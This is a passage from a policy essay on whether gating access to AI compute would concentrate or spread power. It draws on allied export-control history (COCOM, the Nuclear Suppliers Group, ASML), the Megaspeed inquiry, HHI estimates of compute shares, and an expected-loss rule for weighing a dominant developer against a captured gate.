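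They want democracies as a group to stay ahead of China, and they say less about who within the group would be in charge. If Microsoft built a large cluster in Finland, American law would still apply to Microsoft, but the Finnish government could shut off the cluster's electricity. That is a more immediate power than any the allies have over chips already in Virginia. Spreading data centres among allies might therefore check an American front-runner more than the allies' control over chip production does.

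By comparison, a Dutch refusal to let ASML supply TSMC would not affect an American lab until TSMC failed to expand, perhaps a year or more later. In that time, the United States could put enormous pressure on the Dutch government and stop sending ASML the light sources.

### How a state can use other people's chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for money, information and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, mostly because companies find it efficient to use the hub everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can collect information about what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

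Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist financing. In November 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks, although the European Union opposed the sanctions. SWIFT was in Europe, but the United States could threaten its directors and the banks that owned it.

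American chip controls work similarly. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States authority over goods made abroad with American technology, and practically every advanced chip factory uses some. The United States used this authority in 2020 to order a Taiwanese company to stop supplying a Chinese one. Cloud providers' records could also give it a good idea of who is training large models and where.

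If the United States can overrule the Netherlands or Taiwan in this way, counting the states that hold a stage of production overstates how many decide independently. But carrying out threats also harms the United States, since punishing ASML too harshly would damage the American chip supply. Threatening too often also gives others a reason to design American technology out of their products, though for EUV machines that would take many years.

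### What allied resistance has achieved

The Dutch government at first gave way to American pressure fairly easily. In 2018 it licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to China. American officials lobbied against this, and the government let the licence lapse in 2019 before ASML had shipped the machine.

The allies resisted more strongly after October 2022, when the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking machines to China and asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Both countries agreed in outline in January 2023, but Japan's rules took effect only in July and the Dutch rules in September, and some deliveries continued until the end of the year. China used the time to stock up, and its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The delay considerably weakened the controls but didn't prevent them.

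Cooperation then earned the Netherlands and Japan some independence. In December 2024 the United States extended its authority over foreign-made chip machines bound for China, but exempted these two countries because they had comparable rules. It did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. South Korea had won open-ended permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to bring American machines into their factories in China, but the United States withdrew it in 2025 and replaced it with licences that the companies must apply for every year.

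The Netherlands is campaigning against the MATCH Act to keep the exemption. It wants to keep deciding on ASML's sales itself, even though its decisions have usually been close to what Washington wanted.

China has forced a faster American retreat than any ally has. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare-earth metals, which chipmaking machines and weapons need. Within weeks, the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended its controls. China could make this threat because it doesn't depend on American protection, whereas the Netherlands would risk its place in an alliance by making a similar one.

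These episodes are modest evidence for premise 5, because they show that allies can delay American decisions about chips and sometimes soften them. They provide almost no evidence for premise 4, because the allies were defending their own companies' sales to China. None of them has tried to limit how much compute an American lab may have, and a front-runner in California would have lost nothing if every objection had succeeded.

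### Nvidia and the Megaspeed inquiry

Companies can also influence the governments that are supposed to control them. In November 2026, such influence became a scandal in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping to move Nvidia's chips to China. Megaspeed denies that the chips went there.

The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) summarizes a joint statement from the US Commerce and Justice departments. According to the statement, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and federal agents inspected the company's premises. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

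According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the New York Times reported that in August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce agents handling the case. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the senior official over them, had given him permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and passed the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules strictly. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and might taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

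Nobody has shown that the emails caused the pause. The Justice Department may have been worried about the contact, or it may have wanted one department to run the case. Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry (Outlook India, *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*, 2026). As of 1 December, no charges or court filings were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

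Even if nothing improper happened, the Commerce Department and Nvidia had close ties. Commerce relied on Nvidia's records to trace the company's chips, and Nvidia's lawyer could reach the official in charge of export controls while that official's agents were investigating an Nvidia customer. A start-up that Commerce had refused a licence would struggle to get the same attention. The US government also has a financial interest in the industry it regulates. It bought about 10% of Intel in 2025, and President Trump required 25% of the proceeds as a condition of letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

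Other parts of the government did push back. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was sending Nvidia's technology to China, and tougher export rules followed within days of the scandal. Rival departments can expose each other's failures, which is a check on a company that has befriended only one of them. But both departments answer to the president, so this check is much weaker if the company has befriended him.

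### The committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc

Western governments have run a shared system of technology controls before. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) operated in Paris from 1950 to 1994 and eventually had 17 members, including the United States, Japan and most of NATO. The members kept common lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries. COCOM had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

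Decisions, including adding an item to the list or removing one, had to be unanimous. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. The rules would have let Luxembourg block an American computer sale to Moscow, but the United States used the veto far more than any other member, and there is no well-known case of a small member stopping an important American export.

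The allies had more success at loosening the rules. Britain and others pressed for a revision in 1954, which made the list much shorter. The members then also applied stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain abandoned the extra limits in 1957 without American consent, and most of the others followed. The United States kept its complete embargo on China. Under a 1951 law, it could cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but presidents were reluctant to use the law against allies they needed.

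European governments defeated the United States most clearly outside the committee. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. He barred American companies' European subsidiaries, and European companies using American designs, from supplying equipment for it. The ban was an early version of the foreign direct product rule. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told the companies to honour their contracts, and the French government formally ordered one American-owned firm to deliver. The United States punished several of the companies, then dropped the sanctions in November.

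The resistance worked because four of America's most important allies acted together and could give direct orders to companies on their own territory. The Netherlands has the same legal power over ASML today but would find it hard to act alone. It might do better if Japan and South Korea joined, since the MATCH Act's approach would also cover their companies.

COCOM probably delayed the Soviet Union's access to advanced computers, although central planning also held back the Soviet computer industry. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba broke COCOM's rules by secretly selling the Soviet navy's suppliers machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The US Congress responded by banning imports from both companies for three years, but the other members had no comparable way to punish an American firm.

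After the Cold War, governments would no longer accept controls as tight as COCOM's. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996, lets each member decide for itself what to export.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting the following year to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a change to its guidelines. But the guidelines aren't legally binding and each government issues its own export licences, so members can't block one another's sales.

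Small members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tested their power in 2008, when the United States sought an exemption allowing countries to sell nuclear fuel and reactors to India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others objected. Each had a formal veto, and a meeting in August ended without agreement. American officials, including President Bush, then lobbied the objecting governments heavily. India restated its promise not to carry out more nuclear tests, and the text of the exemption changed slightly. The group approved it on 6 September, about two weeks after the August meeting.

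A large member can hold out for much longer. China has kept India from joining the group since 2016, even though the United States supports India's membership. In 2001 Russia delivered fuel to an Indian reactor even though 32 of the group's 34 members at the time had called the sale inconsistent with Russia's commitments.

The group has still made nuclear technology harder to buy, particularly since 1992, when its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted international inspection of all their nuclear activities. Most members have followed that rule most of the time, because few want more countries to have nuclear weapons. Members agree much less often when a powerful member wants an exception for a friendly country.

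COCOM and the Nuclear Suppliers Group were both set up to keep technology away from outsiders. COCOM had no authority over how many computers the Pentagon bought, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has none over the size of the American arsenal. A compute alliance modelled on either could keep chips from China while letting an American lab buy them without limit. To restrain that lab, the United States would have to give its allies a say over training runs on American soil, which it never did with its nuclear weapons.

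## How to compare the two outcomes

Testing premise 5 requires comparing a world that has a compute gate with the same world without one. This takes a measure of how concentrated power is in each world and a way to weigh dangers that may never happen. Shares of compute are the natural starting point because the data are fairly good, but they can only partly settle the comparison.

### Shares of compute by lab, owner and country

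Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading labs used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models.

| Lab | Compute used, million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

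The squared shares add up to an HHI of about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 labs of equal size. Taking the values within each lab's range that move the index furthest, the HHI could be as low as 2,060 (4.9 equal-sized labs) or as high as 2,810 (3.6). The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because five separate errors would all have to push the index in the same direction.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If its compute was also 42% of OpenAI's, the HHI would be about 2,320, so even a large error in one lab's figure doesn't change the index much.

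The choice of market changes the HHI far more. Epoch AI thinks the five labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute. On its reference estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, their combined share was 38% and OpenAI's was 11%. The five labs contribute about 325 to the HHI for the whole world. If all other users were tiny, the total would also be about 325, the same as in a market with 31 equal-sized users. The narrow market is a better guide to who can train a frontier model today, while the wide one shows how much compute other people could redirect to a rival.

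Five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Their shares give an HHI of at least 1,240, which is equivalent to at most about eight equal-sized owners. If no other owner has more than Oracle, the HHI can't exceed about 1,380.

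The ownership figures are also uncertain. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the five owners' share at about two thirds of the total. Estimates of Google's own chips range from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and that range alone would put the lower HHI figure anywhere from about 1,130 to 1,300. Errors in estimates of Nvidia's chip sales matter less, because they would raise or lower most owners' totals together.

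Compute looks close to a monopoly when measured by country. The United States accounted for about three quarters of the compute in the clusters Epoch AI had recorded by May 2025, and China for 15%. Those shares give an HHI of about 5,850, equivalent to 1.7 equal-sized states. They are shares of the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), not of all the chips in the world. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds.

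The newer shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% and about 10%, are based on customs records and are equivalent to 1.9 equal-sized states. This result isn't completely secure, because it would rise above two if the American share fell below about 70%. But the American share is rising, since the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何映辰, 2026).

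| Who counts as one actor | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized actors | Fewest actors with half the compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labs, among the leading five | OpenAI, 28% | 2,220 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Labs, in the whole world | OpenAI, 11% | at least 325 | at most 31 | 5 or more |
| Owners, in the whole world | Google, 25% | at least 1,240 | at most 8 | 3 |
| Countries, compute sold since 2022 | United States, 72% | at least 5,280 | at most 1.9 | 1 |

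The comparison must use the same unit in both worlds, because changing it partway through could make these figures support almost any conclusion. The gate appears to concentrate power if we count five labs without it and one government with it, but it appears to spread power if we count one front-runner without it and five allied states with it. People who disagree about the right unit should run the comparison once with each.

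All these figures are also going out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through 2026, more than half of today's compute was added after the December 2025 estimates.

### What the shares leave out

China's share could be from 5% to 18%, depending on what one counts. It has about 18% of AI chips by number but only 10% of computing power, because many of its chips are slower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's compute at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling would bring that share to 8% or 9%.

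None of this affects the HHI much, because the index squares each share and so depends mostly on the largest one. China contributes 25 points if its share is 5% and 324 points if it is 18%, while the United States contributes more than 5,000. The index is therefore a poor guide to whether the second-largest country could field a serious rival, which is the main question for anyone worried about a front-runner.

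Owning a chip also differs from deciding what runs on it. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. A Chinese developer whose models run in an American data centre gains influence without owning any compute there, but it could lose access to the data centre if the owner or the American government objected.

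The HHI also doesn't show which actors control others. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes an alternative, the Net Control index, which follows ownership through chains of companies. The article cites a finding that less than 2% of shareholders are enough to control more than 80% of the world's listed capital. Google supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, but doesn't control its decisions today. If it did, treating the two as one lab would raise the HHI among the five labs from 2,220 to about 3,220, equivalent to 3.1 equal-sized labs.

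Even within one dataset, the choice of statistic can change how concentrated a market looks. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business ties between companies instead of chips. Among 740 organisations in compute and hardware, the HHI is only 540, equivalent to about 18 organisations of equal size. But the top tenth account for 86% of the total, and the paper calls the supply chain highly concentrated. Both descriptions are accurate, because a market can have 18 substantial participants and hundreds of negligible ones, though the 18 matter more for stopping a front-runner.

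### Who can act, who can stop them and for how long

Shares of compute show neither who can stop an actor nor who can replace it, so a comparison needs some more direct measures.

One way to compare the two outcomes is by the size of the smallest group that can act alone and the size of the smallest group that can stop it. Counting people is often better than counting institutions, because AI could replace the staff whose cooperation a leader now needs. In the extreme case that Forethought considers, one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping to seize power. By this measure, a gate should count as an improvement only if misusing it would take more people than misusing the leading lab, or if outsiders could stop the misuse more easily.

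A government's ability to stop a company depends far more on law than on chips. Epoch AI finds that private companies' share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

*Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) combines this idea with the HHI. It lists every group just large enough to carry a decision, divides power equally among each group's members, averages each member's share across the groups, and adds the squares of the resulting shares. The hypothetical agreement in which any three of five countries can approve a training run has an HHI of 2,000. If approval instead requires the United States and any one of the other four, the United States has half the power and the HHI rises to 3,125, even though each of the five countries still has one vote.

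Another measure is how long a rival would need to catch up. If the leader has r times as much compute as its rival, and the rival's annual growth factor is g times the leader's, the rival catches up after ln(r)/ln(g) years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic. Over the previous year, OpenAI's compute had grown about 4.5-fold and Anthropic's about 5.7-fold, so g was about 1.26. At those rates, Anthropic would catch up in roughly 20 months. But if Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 was at the top of Epoch AI's range, it grew only fourfold, and Anthropic wasn't catching up.

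Gatekeepers can be much harder to catch up with than labs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. A customer refused by Nvidia and its American competitors would wait a long time for a substitute. On this measure, a captured gatekeeper early in the supply chain could be worse than a dominant lab, because a lab's methods leak to its rivals.

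Whether anyone could undo the arrangement matters more than how bad it looks at first. Sienicki and Sienicki count human disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to get it back. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a dominant developer could cause this by using its advantage to forcibly shut down every other AI programme. A gate is usually easier to undo at first, since a legislature can repeal a licensing law, but someone who took control of the gate could use it to shut down the same programmes. The useful test is whether the people who would want to end the arrangement would still have the means to do so after several years.

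A final question is how bad the worst likely holder would be. Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A project leader could control a dominant lab, while heads of state and military officials are well placed to take over a public gate. Elections help remove a bad holder, but they also keep bringing in new holders who might be bad. If each new government independently had a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the gate, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of five would be willing. It is therefore a mistake to judge a public gate by the officials who set it up. A company whose founder keeps voting control has the opposite problem, because a bad founder might stay for decades.

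### A rule for weighing the two dangers

A simple inequality can bring these considerations together. Let p0 be the chance that one developer comes to dominate without the gate, and p1 the chance with it. L is the loss if that happens. Let q be the chance that somebody captures the gate and uses it to take power, and G the loss from that. The expected loss is p0 × L without the gate and p1 × L + q × G with it. So the gate leaves power less concentrated, on average, if

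(p0 − p1) × L > q × G.

Suppose both losses equal L, p0 is 0.20, p1 is 0.12 and q is 0.05. The gate avoids a loss of 0.08 L and adds a loss of 0.05 L, so it passes. If p1 were 0.18, the gate would avoid only 0.02 L and fail. These inputs are illustrative, and the table varies them, with losses as multiples of L.

| Case | p0 | p1 | q | G ÷ L | Loss avoided | Loss added | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
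| Original example | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Passes |
| Weaker gate | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Fails |
| Gate mainly restrains the leader's rivals | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.05 | Fails |
| Dominance unlikely anyway | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Fails |
| Dominance likely | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Passes |
| Capture twice as likely | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Fails |
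| Captured gate half as bad | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.025 | Passes |
| Captured gate twice as bad | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Fails |

In the original example, the gate prevents 40% of the cases in which one developer would have dominated. At that rate, with equal losses and a 5% chance of capture, the gate passes only if p0 is above 12.5%. Modest disagreements about any of the inputs can reverse the answer, which may be why well-informed people reach opposite conclusions about compute controls.

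It is easier to tell from the evidence whether p1 is above or below p0 than to estimate the difference. A control that restrains only the leader's rivals probably makes p1 higher than p0, and such a control fails even if its keepers are trustworthy. The size of the difference is much harder to estimate because no government has yet used compute to restrain a front-runner.

The evidence on p0 mostly rules out extremes. AI is speeding up AI research, so a value near zero seems too low. But the leading labs remain close together, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives reasons why the winner might not take all: several developers could reach advanced AI at about the same time, or espionage and independent discovery could make it impossible to monopolise. Estimates of q depend on a few historical cases and on how independent the gatekeepers are. The ratio of G to L is almost entirely a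 matter of judgement, though the measures of reversibility and of the worst likely holder can inform it.

The front-runner might be the one who captures the gate, and if p1 already includes those cases, adding q × G counts them twice. If half of all captures are counted twice, the added loss falls from 0.05 to 0.025, which still exceeds the 0.02 that the weaker gate avoids.

The comparison also depends on the period it covers. A 1% annual chance of capture comes to about 5% over five years and 18% over twenty. If the benefit stayed at 0.08, the gate in the original example would stop passing after about eight years. But the chance that one developer dominates would also grow over time, so all the probabilities have to cover the same period.

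A gate that nobody captures can still do harm by giving officials and suppliers more influence than they should have. In the original example, the gate passes by 0.03 L, so it would fail if this everyday harm exceeded 3% of L, the loss from a dominant developer. The harm could easily exceed that threshold if L is the loss from a company that overcharges everyone, but it would have to be very large to do so if L is the permanent end of self-government.

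Someone who thinks p1 = 0.12 and p1 = 0.18 are equally likely should use the average, 0.15. The loss avoided is then 0.05, which equals the loss added. In that case, finding out how well the gate works would be more useful than arguing about whether to build it.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against combining different routes to catastrophe in one universal risk equation. Their warning applies here because a company that dominates through better research and an official who misuses a licence would harm different people in different ways. The rule can't make those harms comparable, but it requires anyone who favours or opposes a gate to state how they are comparing them, and it makes it clear when an argument mentions only one side of the inequality.

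### Evidence about a world that never happens

Nobody will observe p0 if governments adopt a gate, or p1 if they don't. Researchers in other fields face the same problem, and their methods can help somewhat.

Natural experiments use an event that cut off some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Akimitsu cites work by Barrot and Sauvagnat on natural disasters that struck suppliers. The suppliers' customers suffered large losses, particularly when the input was specialised and hard to replace. This is good evidence that refusing chips could hurt a lab badly. It is much weaker evidence about power, because nobody chose which customers to cut off or offered to restore supply in return for a favour.

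Export controls are a closer comparison. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. But it is hard to say how much of Huawei's rise was due to the American decision, because smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion of other AI chips into China between April and July, and China itself limited H20 imports after the United States lifted the restriction.

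Researchers don't know how much compute the controls kept out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines one estimate based on chips that allegedly left legal supply chains with another based on the number of black-market sellers and their volumes. The first estimate assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggled compute, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion. Chinese companies acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from domestic factories, so their total could be anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million. Because that total might be off by a factor of nearly two, the effect of the controls can't be measured precisely.

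The November export rule might allow a cleaner test, because researchers could compare data centres just above its limit on compute for Chinese companies with those just below. Many operators will probably stay below the limit on purpose, which would make the comparison unreliable. Even a perfect comparison would show only whether the rule keeps compute from Chinese companies, not whether it makes a dominant American developer more likely.

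Historical analogies can cover bigger changes, but there are too few of them to estimate the chance of capture. Suppose historians agreed on three past gates that closely resembled a compute gate and found that nobody had captured any of them. That record would have an 86% chance of occurring if the true chance of capture were 5%, and still a 12.5% chance if it were 50%. Ruling out a chance above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 independent cases with no captures. History provides far fewer, and historians choose their cases knowing how they ended. COCOM and the nuclear monopoly can still reveal mechanisms that a theorist might have missed, such as an ally giving way under pressure.

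Simulations can explore events with no precedent. Epoch AI, for example, has modelled a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply by tracing chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others. It estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States. But the tables describe ordinary trade, and in a crisis AI companies might outbid carmakers for the remaining chips, or governments might seize them.

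Small changes to a simulation's assumptions can also change its result a lot. In Epoch AI's illustration of Anthropic and OpenAI's growing share of compute, the two would hold about 80% after five years if their combined share grew by a third each year, but 40% if it grew by 15%. A simulation is therefore more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for estimating p0. Exercises in which people play governments and labs have the same limitation, and players may also take risks they would not take in office.

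Forecasters could estimate p0 and p1 directly, by giving the chance that one developer dominates if governments adopt a gate and if they don't. But governments are more likely to adopt a gate when the danger is already high, which can make a gate that reduces the risk appear to increase it. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safer. In a dangerous world, one developer has a 30% chance of dominating without a gate and a 20% chance with one. In a safer world, the chances are 5% and 3%. If governments adopt gates in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safer ones, an accurate forecaster will put the chance of dominance at about 17% if governments adopt a gate and 10% if they don't.

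Forecasters can reduce this bias by considering cases where the decision was close to random, such as a bill that passes or fails by one vote, so that the worlds they compare are otherwise nearly the same. They can also forecast things that will be measured whichever way the decision goes, such as the leading lab's share of compute or the gap between the best two models in 2028. A good record on those questions would be some reason to trust the same people's estimates of p0 and p1, but a forecaster can be excellent at predicting next year's chip sales and have no idea what a government would do with a decisive lead.
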